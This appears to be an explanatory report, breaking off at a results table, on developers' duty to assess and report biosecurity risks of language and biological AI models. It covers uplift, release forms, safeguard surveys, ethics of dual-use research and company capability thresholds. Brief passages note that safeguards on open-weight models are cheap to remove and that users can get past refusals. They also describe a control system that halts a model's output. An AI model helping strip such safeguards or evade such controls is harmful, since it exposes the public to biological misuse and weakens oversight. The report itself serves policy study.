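# The Responsibility of Researchers to Identify and Report Biosecurity Risks Before Releasing AI Models

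## The models, the people who build them and the harm at issue

Biosecurity is the work of keeping people from deliberately making, acquiring or releasing harmful biological agents, while biosafety deals with accidents. For most of its history, biosecurity concerned laboratories, pathogen collections and the firms that sell synthetic DNA. It now also concerns artificial intelligence (AI), because some AI models help people do biology, and a few may help someone make a biological weapon or make an existing pathogen more dangerous. A model's developers have it before anyone else, so they have the first chance to look for that danger and report it. Scientists, companies and governments disagree about how far developers have a duty to do so and who should check the results.

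### Two kinds of model

A frontier language model is a general-purpose text model that is among the most capable of its time, usually built by a large company. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer questions in ordinary language and, with extra software, can plan and carry out multi-step tasks. A harmless example is CRISPR-GPT, a research system for gene editing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how it helped junior researchers plan experiments in which they successfully edited genes.

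A biological AI model learns from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, instead of ordinary text. The user typically supplies a sequence or a design goal, and the model returns either a new sequence or a prediction, such as the shape a protein will fold into or the effect of a mutation. One such model, ESM3, generated a working fluorescent protein, a type of protein biologists use to make parts of a cell glow. Its sequence was only 58% identical to that of the nearest known fluorescent protein.

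Anyone can type a question into a chatbot, but specialised biological models take much more skill to use. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes how its writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor, and understood little of the results.

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, drew the distinction that later writers have kept. He argues that language models mainly increase the number of people able to do harm, by gathering scattered knowledge, tailoring it to the reader and raising points the reader did not know to ask about. His historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons and failed, although a trained virologist led the work. Sandbrink thinks tailored advice might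 have helped the virologist overcome some of his errors, but grants that the programme also failed for other reasons.

Biological AI models that design proteins or other agents mainly increase the severity of the worst possible harm. Some biologists hypothesise that natural pathogens face a trade-off between how easily they spread and how severe a disease they cause. If they are right, a good enough design tool might let an expert group escape the trade-off and make something worse than evolution would produce. Few people have the skill to do that. The combination of language models and design tools therefore matters a great deal in Sandbrink's scheme, because a language model that enabled beginners to use a design tool would increase both the number of people who could cause harm and the severity of the harm they could cause.

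Sandbrink called most of these risks speculative in 2023, but developers have begun to combine language models with biological tools. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, a language model for the life sciences released in April 2026, connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, according to Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026). Chan and colleagues note that Claude has designed new proteins on its own that worked in experiments. Large developers have devoted a brief to such combinations, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), though it excludes many tools that only classify or check data. Some experts Teran interviewed had seen a pause in linking language models to outside biological tools, possibly because Anthropic and OpenAI were being cautious.

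The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly enables novices or makes existing experts more efficient. OpenAI and Anthropic consider both groups. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) names "people with minimal expertise" alongside highly skilled actors. Anthropic, as *BioTIER* (2026) explains, distinguishes help for people with basic training who want a known weapon from help for experts who want a new one. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead argues that biological tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a separate policy. If they do pose greater risks, researchers have put most of their effort into the lesser danger, because the few biosecurity studies published by 2025 mainly assessed language models, according to *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological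 AI models* by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025).

### Capabilities of concern, and uplift

Almost any biological knowledge can be used for good or harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information needed to make a weapon is also needed to make an antidote or a vaccine. "Dangerous biology" is therefore far too broad a category to test for, and Pannu and colleagues try to narrow it.

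Their term for a model's ability to help cause large-scale biological harm is "capability of concern." They start from dual-use research of concern, the US government's term for life-science research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm. US policy already sorts this research into categories, and for each category they ask what a model would have to do to produce the same result. The list covers making a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, infect new hosts or last longer in the environment; helping it escape immunity, treatment or detection; making toxins more potent; and helping someone build a pandemic pathogen from scratch. At the time of writing, scientists had fully achieved and validated only one of their examples, which concerned immune evasion.

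The categories describe what a model does and name no pathogens. A list of pathogens makes clear what it covers, and it still works for controlling who may hold an organism. But it cannot include pathogens that nobody has made yet, and people who rely on it may stop watching for threats that are not on it.

Among these categories, Pannu and colleagues put pandemics first, as does most of the wider literature. They do so because of how the harm spreads. A toxin or a non-contagious germ can kill many people, but the harm is limited to those exposed to it. A contagious pathogen passes from person to person without further help from the attacker, and the measures needed to contain it do harm too. Evaluators also lack the resources to test every model for every conceivable misuse, so it makes sense to start with the risks that would do the most harm if missed. Pannu and colleagues admit that this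 departs from ordinary biosafety practice, which pays more attention to smaller, more common accidents.

So the priority rests on the size of the worst case, because few attacks have occurred. Transformer notes that the anthrax letters of 2001, the deadliest use of a bioweapon in modern US history, killed five people, even though the country produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. Scientists have used biological AI models to generate whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which proved viable, but Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and experiments confirmed it. Even with a confirmed design, an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, weaponise it and release it, as Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND,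 explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026).

Because so many steps happen outside the model, the important measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Suppose 100 beginners attempt a laboratory task with a search engine and 10 succeed, while another 100 attempt it with a search engine and a model and 15 succeed. The uplift is five percentage points, a 50% increase over the original rate. If only 10 people in the second group had succeeded, the uplift would be zero, even if the model's answers sounded expert.

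The same model can give different people different amounts of uplift. Chan and colleagues think someone with basic university training in biology may gain more than a complete novice because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. A state weapons programme may gain proportionally little, but even a small gain could matter more there because of its staff and equipment. The concept of uplift also fits language models better than biological ones. Researchers have run uplift tests on chatbots, with mixed results, but they can't put questions to a model that takes in only sequences. Pannu and colleagues say evaluators will need other methods for such models.

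### Forms of release

A developer's options for dealing with a danger it finds late depend on whether and how it released the model. Isomorphic Labs and Nabla, two companies that design drugs with AI, give outsiders no access to their latest tools. Under managed access, the developer admits only users whose identity and purpose it has checked, normally through a controlled service. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind this way. A public service such as ChatGPT is open to nearly anyone, but the weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) stay on the company's computers. With open weights, the developer publishes those numbers for anyone to download and run.

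A developer that keeps a model's weights can still close accounts, add a filter or shut the service down after release, though it cannot take back answers that users already have. Access checks can also fail. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release in April 2026 and gave access only to vetted cybersecurity partners, but Teran mentions reports of unauthorised access within days of the announcement.

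*Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that nobody can recall open weights once they are released, and that users can get round the safeguards that came with them. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight language models and found them quite comparable to frontier models in capability, with safeguards that were trivial and cheap to remove. Guerra adds that such models support open research and let people work without depending on a company. Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders know little about what the private tools can do, which Teran says makes them harder to govern.

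### Who builds biological models, and what they document

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has produced the broadest count of what builders do before release. Its *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026), by David Atanasov, Niccolò Zanichelli and Jean-Stanislas Denain, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including a small number of frontier language models. The researchers found roughly 34,000 candidate papers in academic databases, then used language models to discard the irrelevant ones and extract the details of each AI model from the rest. They reviewed 72 notable models by hand, chosen for reasons such as heavy citation or publication in *Nature* or *Science*.

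Universities built the vast majority of the models, followed by research institutes and companies. Companies are far more prominent among the notable models. Most of the models are small, and their builders seem to run short of good data before they run short of computing power, so a university group can build one without a large company's budget. About one in five models (253) adapts an existing one, and 58 of those start from ESM-2, a family of protein models. The precautions that a base model's developers take or skip can therefore affect dozens of other groups. Pannu and colleagues point out that academic custom favours publishing code and weights.

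Epoch AI looked for three practices. It found a documented risk assessment, meaning a formal process before release such as threat modelling or consultation with biosecurity experts, for 2.5% of the models. It found a risk-related evaluation, which tests whether the model can do something dangerous, for 2.3%, and a safeguard, which limits misuse, for 3.2%. Of the frontier language models, 95% had a safeguard, compared with 1.4% of all other models. Language models also make up 60% of the models with a risk assessment, which leaves about a dozen biological models with an assessment on record, out of well over a thousand.

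Around half the database consists of tools for engineering proteins or designing small molecules, and many of those may have nothing of pandemic scale to assess, so these numbers do not show that a thousand research groups neglected a danger. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier survey of 57 leading biological tools by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They rated 13 tools Red, for high concern, and 15 Amber, for case-by-case follow-up. About half got neither label. However, Chan and colleagues report from the same survey that 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. They also report no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could get it, so builders of the riskier tools were apparently no more guarded than others.

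Epoch's database is built from papers, so a laboratory that discussed the dangers but wrote nothing down counts the same as one that never considered them. A statement that the benefits outweigh the risks did not count as a safeguard, which seems right. Epoch's staff checked by hand every entry that showed a safeguard, but outside the notable models they relied on software for the entries that showed none, so mistakes probably lower the reported shares of models with safeguards more than they raise them. They left out papers they would have had to buy, had information on organisations for only about 72% of the models, and could see little of what drug and biotechnology companies build in-house. They also did not test whether any safeguard works.

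Even if allowing for errors of this kind doubled the 1.4%, the figure would still be far below 95%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that protections for specialised biological tools tend to lag behind those for general-purpose systems. It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from reporting conventions, since large AI companies publish safety documents with their main releases, while protein design papers have no customary place for such material.

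### Three questions and four views

Can the people who build a model judge its danger themselves? What should they report, to whom and when? What should happen once a model proves dangerous?

Some argue from the ethics of science that researchers personally owe the public an effort to foresee misuse, prevent what they can and report what they find. Others would leave the assessment to developers, arguing that they know their models best and can test them earliest. Advocates of outside review want independent people to examine the riskiest models before training and again before release, because a developer has reasons to find its own work safe. Opponents of heavy duties answer that the evidence of danger is still weak and that the burden would fall mostly on small academic groups doing useful and harmless work.

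## What scientists owe: duties to foresee misuse, prevent it and report it

People on all sides of this dispute tend to accept that scientists should avoid contributing to harm they can foresee, but they disagree about how much this requires. Some argue that it requires almost nothing. In their view, if someone uses a published model to help make a weapon, the attacker chose to do it, and researchers who may have wanted only to design vaccines shouldn't have to answer for a stranger's crime.

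### Is the misuser alone to blame?

Thomas Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the term "scientific isolationism" for the view that scientists may decide what to study and publish without morally weighing how others are likely to use the results. Scientists have often reasoned this way. Douglas's paper *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014) quotes the Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin, who objected when *Time* ran a story about cruise missiles in its science section. Guillemin said that missile development was technology, and that the use and misuse of knowledge were matters for "politicians, engineers and technologists."

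Douglas replies that hardly anyone accepts this reasoning outside science. Most people think a firm whose household cleaning chemicals can also go into illegal drugs should consider who is buying, even though the buyer would be the one making the drugs. Arms manufacturers sometimes protest that they neither intend misuse nor directly cause it. Douglas grants that this may weaken their duty to think about likely uses, but he doesn't think it removes the duty. An attacker can be fully to blame for an attack while the supplier is also to blame for carelessness. Williams-Jones (2026) similarly argues in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that if we ask only what AI and biology researchers were trying to do, we overlook the risks that arise when other people pass the work on and repurpose it.

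Some defenders of isolationism say that knowledge is valuable in itself. Douglas answers that this would justify isolationism only if knowledge were valuable enough to override nearly everything else, and that governments should then fund hospitals and schools only to the extent that they help science.

A supplier's fault depends on what the supplier could have foreseen, and courts use the same idea in negligence cases. Foreseeability differs from probability, because even a very likely event is foreseeable only if a person knows, or ought to know, that it might happen (Australian Treasury, 2019). Courts judge that knowledge as of the time of the act. They then ask what a reasonable person in the same position would have done, so a foreseeable harm does not automatically oblige anyone to stop.

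In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), the philosopher of science Heather Douglas argues that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to avoid recklessness and negligence, and that the pursuit of knowledge doesn't exempt them. Recklessness is knowingly taking an unreasonable risk with other people, and negligence is failing to notice such a risk when a reasonable person would have. A laboratory is therefore reckless if it releases a model after its own tests show serious danger, and negligent if it never considers the danger even though others in its field are openly discussing it. Scientists could leave the job of foreseeing harm to outsiders, but the outsiders would then need power over the research, and scientists would lose much of their independence.

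Negligence may be the more common problem with biological models, since few of their builders have documented any risk assessment. Some builders do accept a duty to consider future misuse. Three people who had helped build Evo, a model trained on genomes, co-wrote *AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024), which describes this duty as an ethical obligation for scientists.

A more practical objection is that nobody can predict how people will use new knowledge. Thomas Douglas separates two versions of it. The first, which he thinks is wrong, is that prediction is futile. Misuse is more likely when there is a clear route from a discovery to a weapon and a known group wants such a weapon. The second is that prediction takes more effort than it is worth. This is harder to dismiss, because a scientist who investigated the possible uses of every experiment and paper would have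 much less time for science. Douglas suggests that a specialist agency could do most of this investigating, or that scientists could rely on simple rules of thumb. A rule of thumb is probably enough to clear a model that predicts crop yields, but it won't help much with one that predicts how viruses change.

### Five conditions and six obligations

The bioethicist Frida Kuhlau and her co-authors tried to say how far the duty extends. Kuhlau and colleagues (2008), in *Taking due care*, set out five criteria for the kind of harm scientists should prevent. Bezuidenhout and Rappert (2012), in *The Ethical Issues of Dual-Use and the Life Sciences*, summarise them roughly as follows:

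- Responsibility depends on a person's social role or position.
- The person must have the professional capacity and ability to act on it.
- The harmful consequences must be reasonably foreseeable.
- The benefits of the research have to be weighed against its risks.
- The results should not be reasonably achievable by other means.

The last condition is ambiguous in this short form. It probably concerns the attacker's other options, since the criteria are meant to identify preventable harm. A scientist who holds back prevents very little if an attacker could easily get the same result elsewhere. But the condition could also concern whether the scientist could get the same benefit more safely.

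Kuhlau and colleagues then used the criteria to judge six obligations that others had proposed for life scientists. They rejected two, preventing bioterrorism and helping to respond to it, as beyond scientists' responsibility. They found it more reasonable to expect scientists to consider the negative implications of their own research, protect access to dangerous material and report activities of concern. On the sixth proposal, that scientists should not publish or share sensitive information, they accepted a duty to protect sensitive knowledge and technology. None of these duties is unconditional. According to the Ethics Blog's description of Kuhlau's later dissertation, researchers should be prepared to limit the spread of their results occasionally.

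*Taking due care* (2008) concludes that responsibility covers "foreseeable and highly probable harm," a standard that is an awkward fit for AI models. A pandemic that someone starts with a model's help could kill millions and is foreseeable, at least in outline, but few people would call it highly probable. Read strictly, the standard would excuse developers from responsibility for the danger that most concerns biosecurity researchers.

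The other problem is what counts as an activity of concern. A training module that Bezuidenhout and Rappert describe has almost the same list of duties, but it words this one as a duty to report activities that arouse suspicion. That sounds like a duty to report other people, such as a colleague who is secretly growing something dangerous. A developer who finds that their own model is dangerous has seen nothing suspicious. Other writers extend the duty to scientists' own work. *The dual use of research ethics committees* lists informing public authorities among the duties that scientists may have, along with stopping the research or not publishing it.

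In a well-known precedent from 2001, Australian scientists published work on a modified mousepox virus. They had hoped it would make rodents infertile, but it killed mice, even vaccinated ones. The scientists themselves drew attention to the potential for misuse, and one said they wanted to warn the public and other scientists. Their decision to publish the result shows how hard it can be to warn people about a risk without also releasing information that could be misused.

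### A student with a model to post

Suppose a doctoral student has built a model that predicts which mutations would help a respiratory virus escape people's existing immunity. She wants vaccine designers to use it. She started with a protein model that a company had released, trained it further on public data and paid for the work with a public grant. Tonight she plans to post a paper and the model's weights online.

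She built the model and is about to release it, so her role clearly gives her some responsibility, and considering the model's misuse is part of her job. Kuhlau and colleagues would not ask her to track terrorist groups, which is outside her job.

The researcher can easily wait a month, publish the paper without the weights or ask someone for advice, but she may be unable to judge how dangerous the model is. Bloomfield and colleagues say that model developers lack expertise in biosecurity. Bezuidenhout and Rappert report that Kuhlau's team did not think individual researchers should have to estimate the probability or size of a misuse, because that is beyond their ability. So she has a duty to ask how dangerous the model is, but it would be unfair to expect her to work that out alone.

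Foreseeability is the easiest condition to apply. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that developers build many biological models for a particular purpose, which they know from the start. Their example is EVEScape, a model for predicting viral mutations that evade immune responses. The student set out to predict immune escape, so she can hardly be surprised if her model does it. The mousepox team was in a different position because it was trying to make something else.

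The answer would be less obvious if she had built a general protein model, because Hanke and colleagues accept that the dangerous capabilities of such models are harder to anticipate. Even then, she should know that other people can change a model after release. Evo's builders left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms out of its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that within weeks of the weights' release, other scientists had trained the model further on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses belonged to a harmless family, but anyone releasing weights since then has had reason to expect that others might add back what the developer left out. Because negligence depends on what a person ought to know at the time, a developer today has a weaker excuse than Evo's builders had.

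The conditions give much less help with weighing benefits against risks. *Dual-use decision making* quotes a common method of multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be. Suppose misuse of the student's model could lead to ten million deaths. If releasing it raises the chance of that by one in a million, the expected deaths are ten. If it raises the chance by one in a hundred million, they are a tenth of a death. She can't tell which probability is closer to the truth, and the number of lives a better vaccine might save could easily fall between those two figures. Kuhlau's account therefore requires scientists to compare benefits with risks but excuses them from estimating the risks.

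Kuhlau and colleagues later proposed a precautionary principle that avoids some of this difficulty. Scientists would have to take precautions whenever there was a "serious and credible concern" about misuse, even if nobody had shown that misuse was probable. The philosopher Steve Clarke has called the principle vague. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, he also objects that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits already takes serious, plausible risks into account, so it is unclear what the principle adds. He seems right that it doesn't settle the student's case, because people who disagree about whether her model is dangerous will also disagree about whether the concern is credible. The principle may be most useful for deciding when she should stop and get advice.

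The researcher may be able to check whether an attacker has other means. If several public models already make the same predictions equally well, hers adds little uplift. If hers is much better, she can't excuse its release on the grounds that attackers have alternatives. It also matters whether she could provide the benefit more safely, for instance by giving vaccine researchers managed access.

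So she should not post the weights tonight. She should write down how someone could misuse the model, show that to her supervisor and ask for expert advice. But two conscientious people could apply all five conditions and still disagree about whether she may post the weights next month. Managed access would also require money and staff to check users, which a doctoral student doesn't have.

### Who else is responsible?

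The student knows the model best, but she probably has the least power and the most to lose from a delayed paper. Her supervisor can stop or change the project. The university can provide advice and decide how its staff release models. The funder can raise concerns before anyone builds the model, when the project is easiest to change. The company that released the original protein model chose its training data and terms of use, which affect every project that builds on it.

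Institutions already divide the work in different ways. According to *Dual use*, from the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), the head of department is responsible for the process but can delegate the assessment. DTU defends having researchers do the assessment because the person who produces the knowledge is likely to understand it best. In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, proposed that the senior project leader make the first judgement. The leader would ask whether one could reasonably anticipate, from current understanding, that others could directly misapply the work. Bezuidenhout and Rappert consider this a high threshold.

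For biological AI models, Hanke and colleagues propose that the lead researcher flag a project and an institutional board support the review. Funders would also check grant applications for dangers, and companies would have an ethics board. Under this plan, the student's supervisor would have raised the issue long before the night of release.

With so many people involved, each can easily assume that the duty belongs to someone else. The student may assume that her supervisor would have objected. The supervisor may take the funder's silence as approval, while the funder expects the university to check. The company can say that it didn't build the final model. Each may be partly right, but the model can still go online without anyone considering the danger.

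Thomas Douglas doubts one excuse for individuals, that holding back generally makes no difference because someone else will soon publish the same thing. In January 2012 scientists working on bird flu agreed to a 60-day pause on research that could make the virus spread more easily between mammals. The pause lasted a year, although any of them could have broken it. Douglas thinks delays of months or years could give others time to prepare rules or defences. He also thinks a person may have reason to avoid joining a group that does wrong, even if their own part is tiny, and compares this with individual contributions to climate change. The comparison helps with a large group of researchers who together create a danger. It is weaker for the student if nobody else is doing similar work, but then her own decision makes more difference.

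Douglas takes more seriously a different excuse, that scientists should do science and let other institutions worry about misuse. Defence lawyers similarly concentrate on their clients and leave the fairness of the system to the courts. A specialist body could avoid repeated work, employ people with the right expertise and judge whole types of research at once. If such a body existed and worked well, the student might owe it little more than honest information.

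Douglas thinks the excuse fails when institutions don't do their share. He noted in 2014 that ethics committees generally look at how researchers conduct a study, and often don't review research without human subjects. A model trained on viral sequences would usually escape such a review. In 2026, Hanke and colleagues still found no legally binding requirements or standard frameworks for reducing misuse of biological models. A 2024 US policy had recommended voluntary review of some computational work. An executive order of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace that policy, but the new version had not appeared when Hanke and colleagues wrote.

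The people who build and approve models can't assume that someone else has checked them for biosecurity risks. Each should at least find out who has and, if nobody has, make sure someone does. This can be much harder for a student who thinks her supervisor is wrong than for a funder or a department head. The Federation of American Scientists' *The “What if?” of Dual-Use Research Awareness* identifies fear of reprisal as a major barrier to reporting, and says researchers have no reliable independent system for reporting concerns or getting advice. Whistleblower law may protect some of them, but a duty to report does little good if researchers have no safe way to do it.

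### What the codes ask for

Scientific bodies have turned parts of this argument into codes of conduct. In 2005 the InterAcademy Panel, a network of science academies, stated that scientists should always consider the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of their work, and that a clear conscience does not justify ignoring possible misuse. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that academies from more than 60 countries endorsed the statement.

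More recently, Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and the InterAcademy Partnership developed the Tianjin guidelines. China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021) presented them to countries that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the guidelines, scientists should consider biosecurity "at all stages of scientific research" and balance benefits against harms when publishing. The guidelines never mention AI or computation, but they cover the misuse of biological data and tools, and they define scientists broadly enough to include funders, managers and people in private companies whose work involves biology. The student, her supervisor and the company all seem to fall within that definition.

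Under the Tianjin text, scientists and institutions should set up ways to prevent and respond to risks, but a researcher who finds a risk has no duty to report it. Other codes have gone further. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* compares eight codes that deal with misuse, and the rules it draws from them include reporting and documenting risks.

More than 100 scientists supported an entreaty on AI from a 2025 meeting at Asilomar in California, according to Hanke and colleagues. It warned that people could use AI tools to make toxins, engineer pathogens or get around regulators, and it called for controls on access to the data that gives models harmful capabilities. Under such controls, the student might have had to explain her plans before training her model. Protein designers have separately promised to test their models for danger before release.

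None of these texts sets a penalty for ignoring it. The Tianjin guidelines are voluntary, and the Asilomar entreaty is an appeal by scientists with no power to enforce it. The World Health Organization's global guidance framework for the life sciences (2022) is advice that governments and institutions can choose whether to follow. A code can still matter if a funder makes it a condition of a grant or a university writes it into its rules. It can also make negligence harder to excuse, since a scientist whose profession has published a warning has less reason to be unaware of the danger.

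The earlier record is not very encouraging, though. Bezuidenhout and Rappert found in 2012 that professional codes had limited relevance to daily laboratory work. In 2003, 32 journals had agreed that editors might reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits, but apparently no journal had yet rejected one on security grounds. About 15 papers across all Nature Publishing Group journals received a special security review in 2005 and 2006. We can't tell from these numbers alone whether very few papers were dangerous or authors and editors were missing the ones that were.

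## The case for leaving assessment to developers

Voluntary codes depend on scientists who can judge their own models and will act on what they find. In self-assessment, a developer uses its own tests and staff to judge how people could misuse its model. Defenders of this approach think developers are better placed to do this than anyone else. Protein designers assess their own models under a public pledge they wrote in 2024, and large AI companies do so under long policies usually called safety frameworks.

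### Why developers may judge best

Developers know what data a model learned from, what they filtered out and what odd behaviour they noticed during training. They can also test versions that nobody else has. Public chatbots refuse many dangerous questions, so an outsider who tests one may learn more about its refusals than about its knowledge. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, staff test a version that almost never refuses, using its most capable settings and the best supporting software they have.

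Developers can also start assessing a model before it is finished. OpenAI plans to test a partly trained model if it expects the model to pose a severe risk before release. A reviewer who sees only the finished model is too late to suggest changes to its training data.

Companies can also change course faster than governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. US officials still hadn't replaced their 2024 policy on dual-use research when Hanke and colleagues wrote in 2026. Tests also go out of date quickly. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each one. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, describes an OpenAI control system that can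 halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. No regulator could act that fast, although companies can loosen their rules as quickly as they can tighten them.

Defenders also argue that dangerous findings are safer with fewer people. A detailed account of how a model could help someone make a weapon would be useful to a weapon-maker, and Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to cut such details from what they publish. This is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weak reason to withhold the findings from a few outsiders. Anthropic now shares its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, so adding five vetted outside reviewers would probably not make a leak much more likely.

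Biologists have regulated themselves before. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year scientists met at Asilomar and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume, and the US government issued its own guidelines in 1976. Defenders of self-governance see this as proof that scientists can be the first to notice a danger and can hold back without a law. But the scientists at Asilomar worried mainly about accidents, and biologists who might be infected in their own labs have a personal reason to be careful that someone posting a model online does not.

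Professional bodies can add some pressure. In its ethics statement, EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, requires researchers to weigh benefits against potential harms to remain in good standing. EBRC also asks them to try to distribute early results openly, so a researcher with a worrying model could cite the statement to justify either posting the model or holding it back.

### The protein designers' pledge

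In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design, part of UW Medicine in Seattle, held a summit on AI safety. Discussions there and afterwards led to a public statement in March 2024, often called Responsible AI x Biodesign. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* reported that more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries had signed it. They included David Baker, the institute's director and a pioneer of protein design. According to GeekWire, researchers at Google DeepMind were not among the early signers, though Google pointed to its own AI principles.

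The signatories promise to work for the benefit of society and to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse." They also promise to evaluate the risks of their AI systems before release. But each team chooses its own tests and decides what result would be bad enough to hold a model back, so two teams could both keep the promise and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

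The promise about DNA is more concrete. A protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, and laboratories usually order the DNA for it from specialist companies, many of which screen orders for dangerous sequences. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* explains that signatories must buy only from providers that follow industry-standard screening practices. Anyone with access to a laboratory's invoices could check whether it has kept this promise. The signatories also want better screening, which DailyAI's *Researchers create voluntary safety rules for AI protein design* (2024) describes as a key part of the initiative.

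But this commitment covers only what signatories buy. The people most likely to misuse a public model are strangers who download it, and they can order DNA from whoever will sell it to them. The commitment does support the companies that screen, because it sends them customers, and better screening would make it harder for strangers to misuse a design, but the commitment can't replace an evaluation before release.

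Signatories also agree to report worrying research practices. Like the earlier codes, this commitment seems to be more about reporting colleagues than about disclosing what one's own model can do.

The public follow-up to the statement has mostly been more signatures. Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) listed 154 signatories in mid-March 2024, and the Institute for Protein Design later counted over 170. Epoch AI's database, which begins about six months after the statement, offers a rough check on whether practice changed. Very few of the models in it had a documented test for dangerous capability, but Epoch AI didn't separate signatories from everyone else, so an outsider can't tell whether the signatories kept their word.

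### How a company reaches a decision

Company frameworks are much more specific. Anthropic says its original policy followed an "if-then" principle: if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, then the company must introduce stricter safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted the same basic design. The current texts differ in some details, and OpenAI's, which dates from April 2025, may not last long. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework.

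A company starts with a threat model, an account of who might use the AI to cause what harm, and how. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It gives a category of risk its closest attention only if there is a plausible route to such harm, staff can measure the relevant capability, people couldn't already cause the harm with older tools, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judges that biology meets all these conditions.

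The company then sets capability thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower threshold for models that could help beginners make known weapons and a higher one for models that could help experts develop new weapons.

Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic calls this threshold CB-1, and *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, matches that label to the policy's definition.

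CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities. Such a team would normally need to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the CB-2 threshold if the team could use it in place of that specialist, from designing the weapon to releasing it.

A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold, High, if it gives people with a basic relevant technical background ("novices") meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided. It reaches the higher threshold, Critical, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's list. It also reaches Critical if, when connected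 to laboratory tools, it could complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human help.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the biology level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. The company runs early-warning tests that should alert it before a model reaches that level.

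These definitions leave a lot to judgement, including how much *uplift* is "significant" or "meaningful". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, points out that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat or 100% of them. In a group of 10,000 novices, that would be either one person or all of them.

A company can also change a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026, two weeks before it judged that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed that threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. It may well be one, but a model that greatly sped up an expert team without replacing a world-leading specialist might have crossed the old threshold and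 not the new one.

OpenAI then tests the model, first with automated tests. For each one, it sets a score in advance that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. If the results leave doubt, OpenAI's advisers can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to get answers out of it.

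OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-Rosalind-6, the October 2026 version of its life-sciences model, shows how much depends on scoring. The model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, but refuses fewer biology questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives results from a test of hazardous biological knowledge that OpenAI developed with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy:

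| | Refused | Correct, refusals not counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% | 78.3% |
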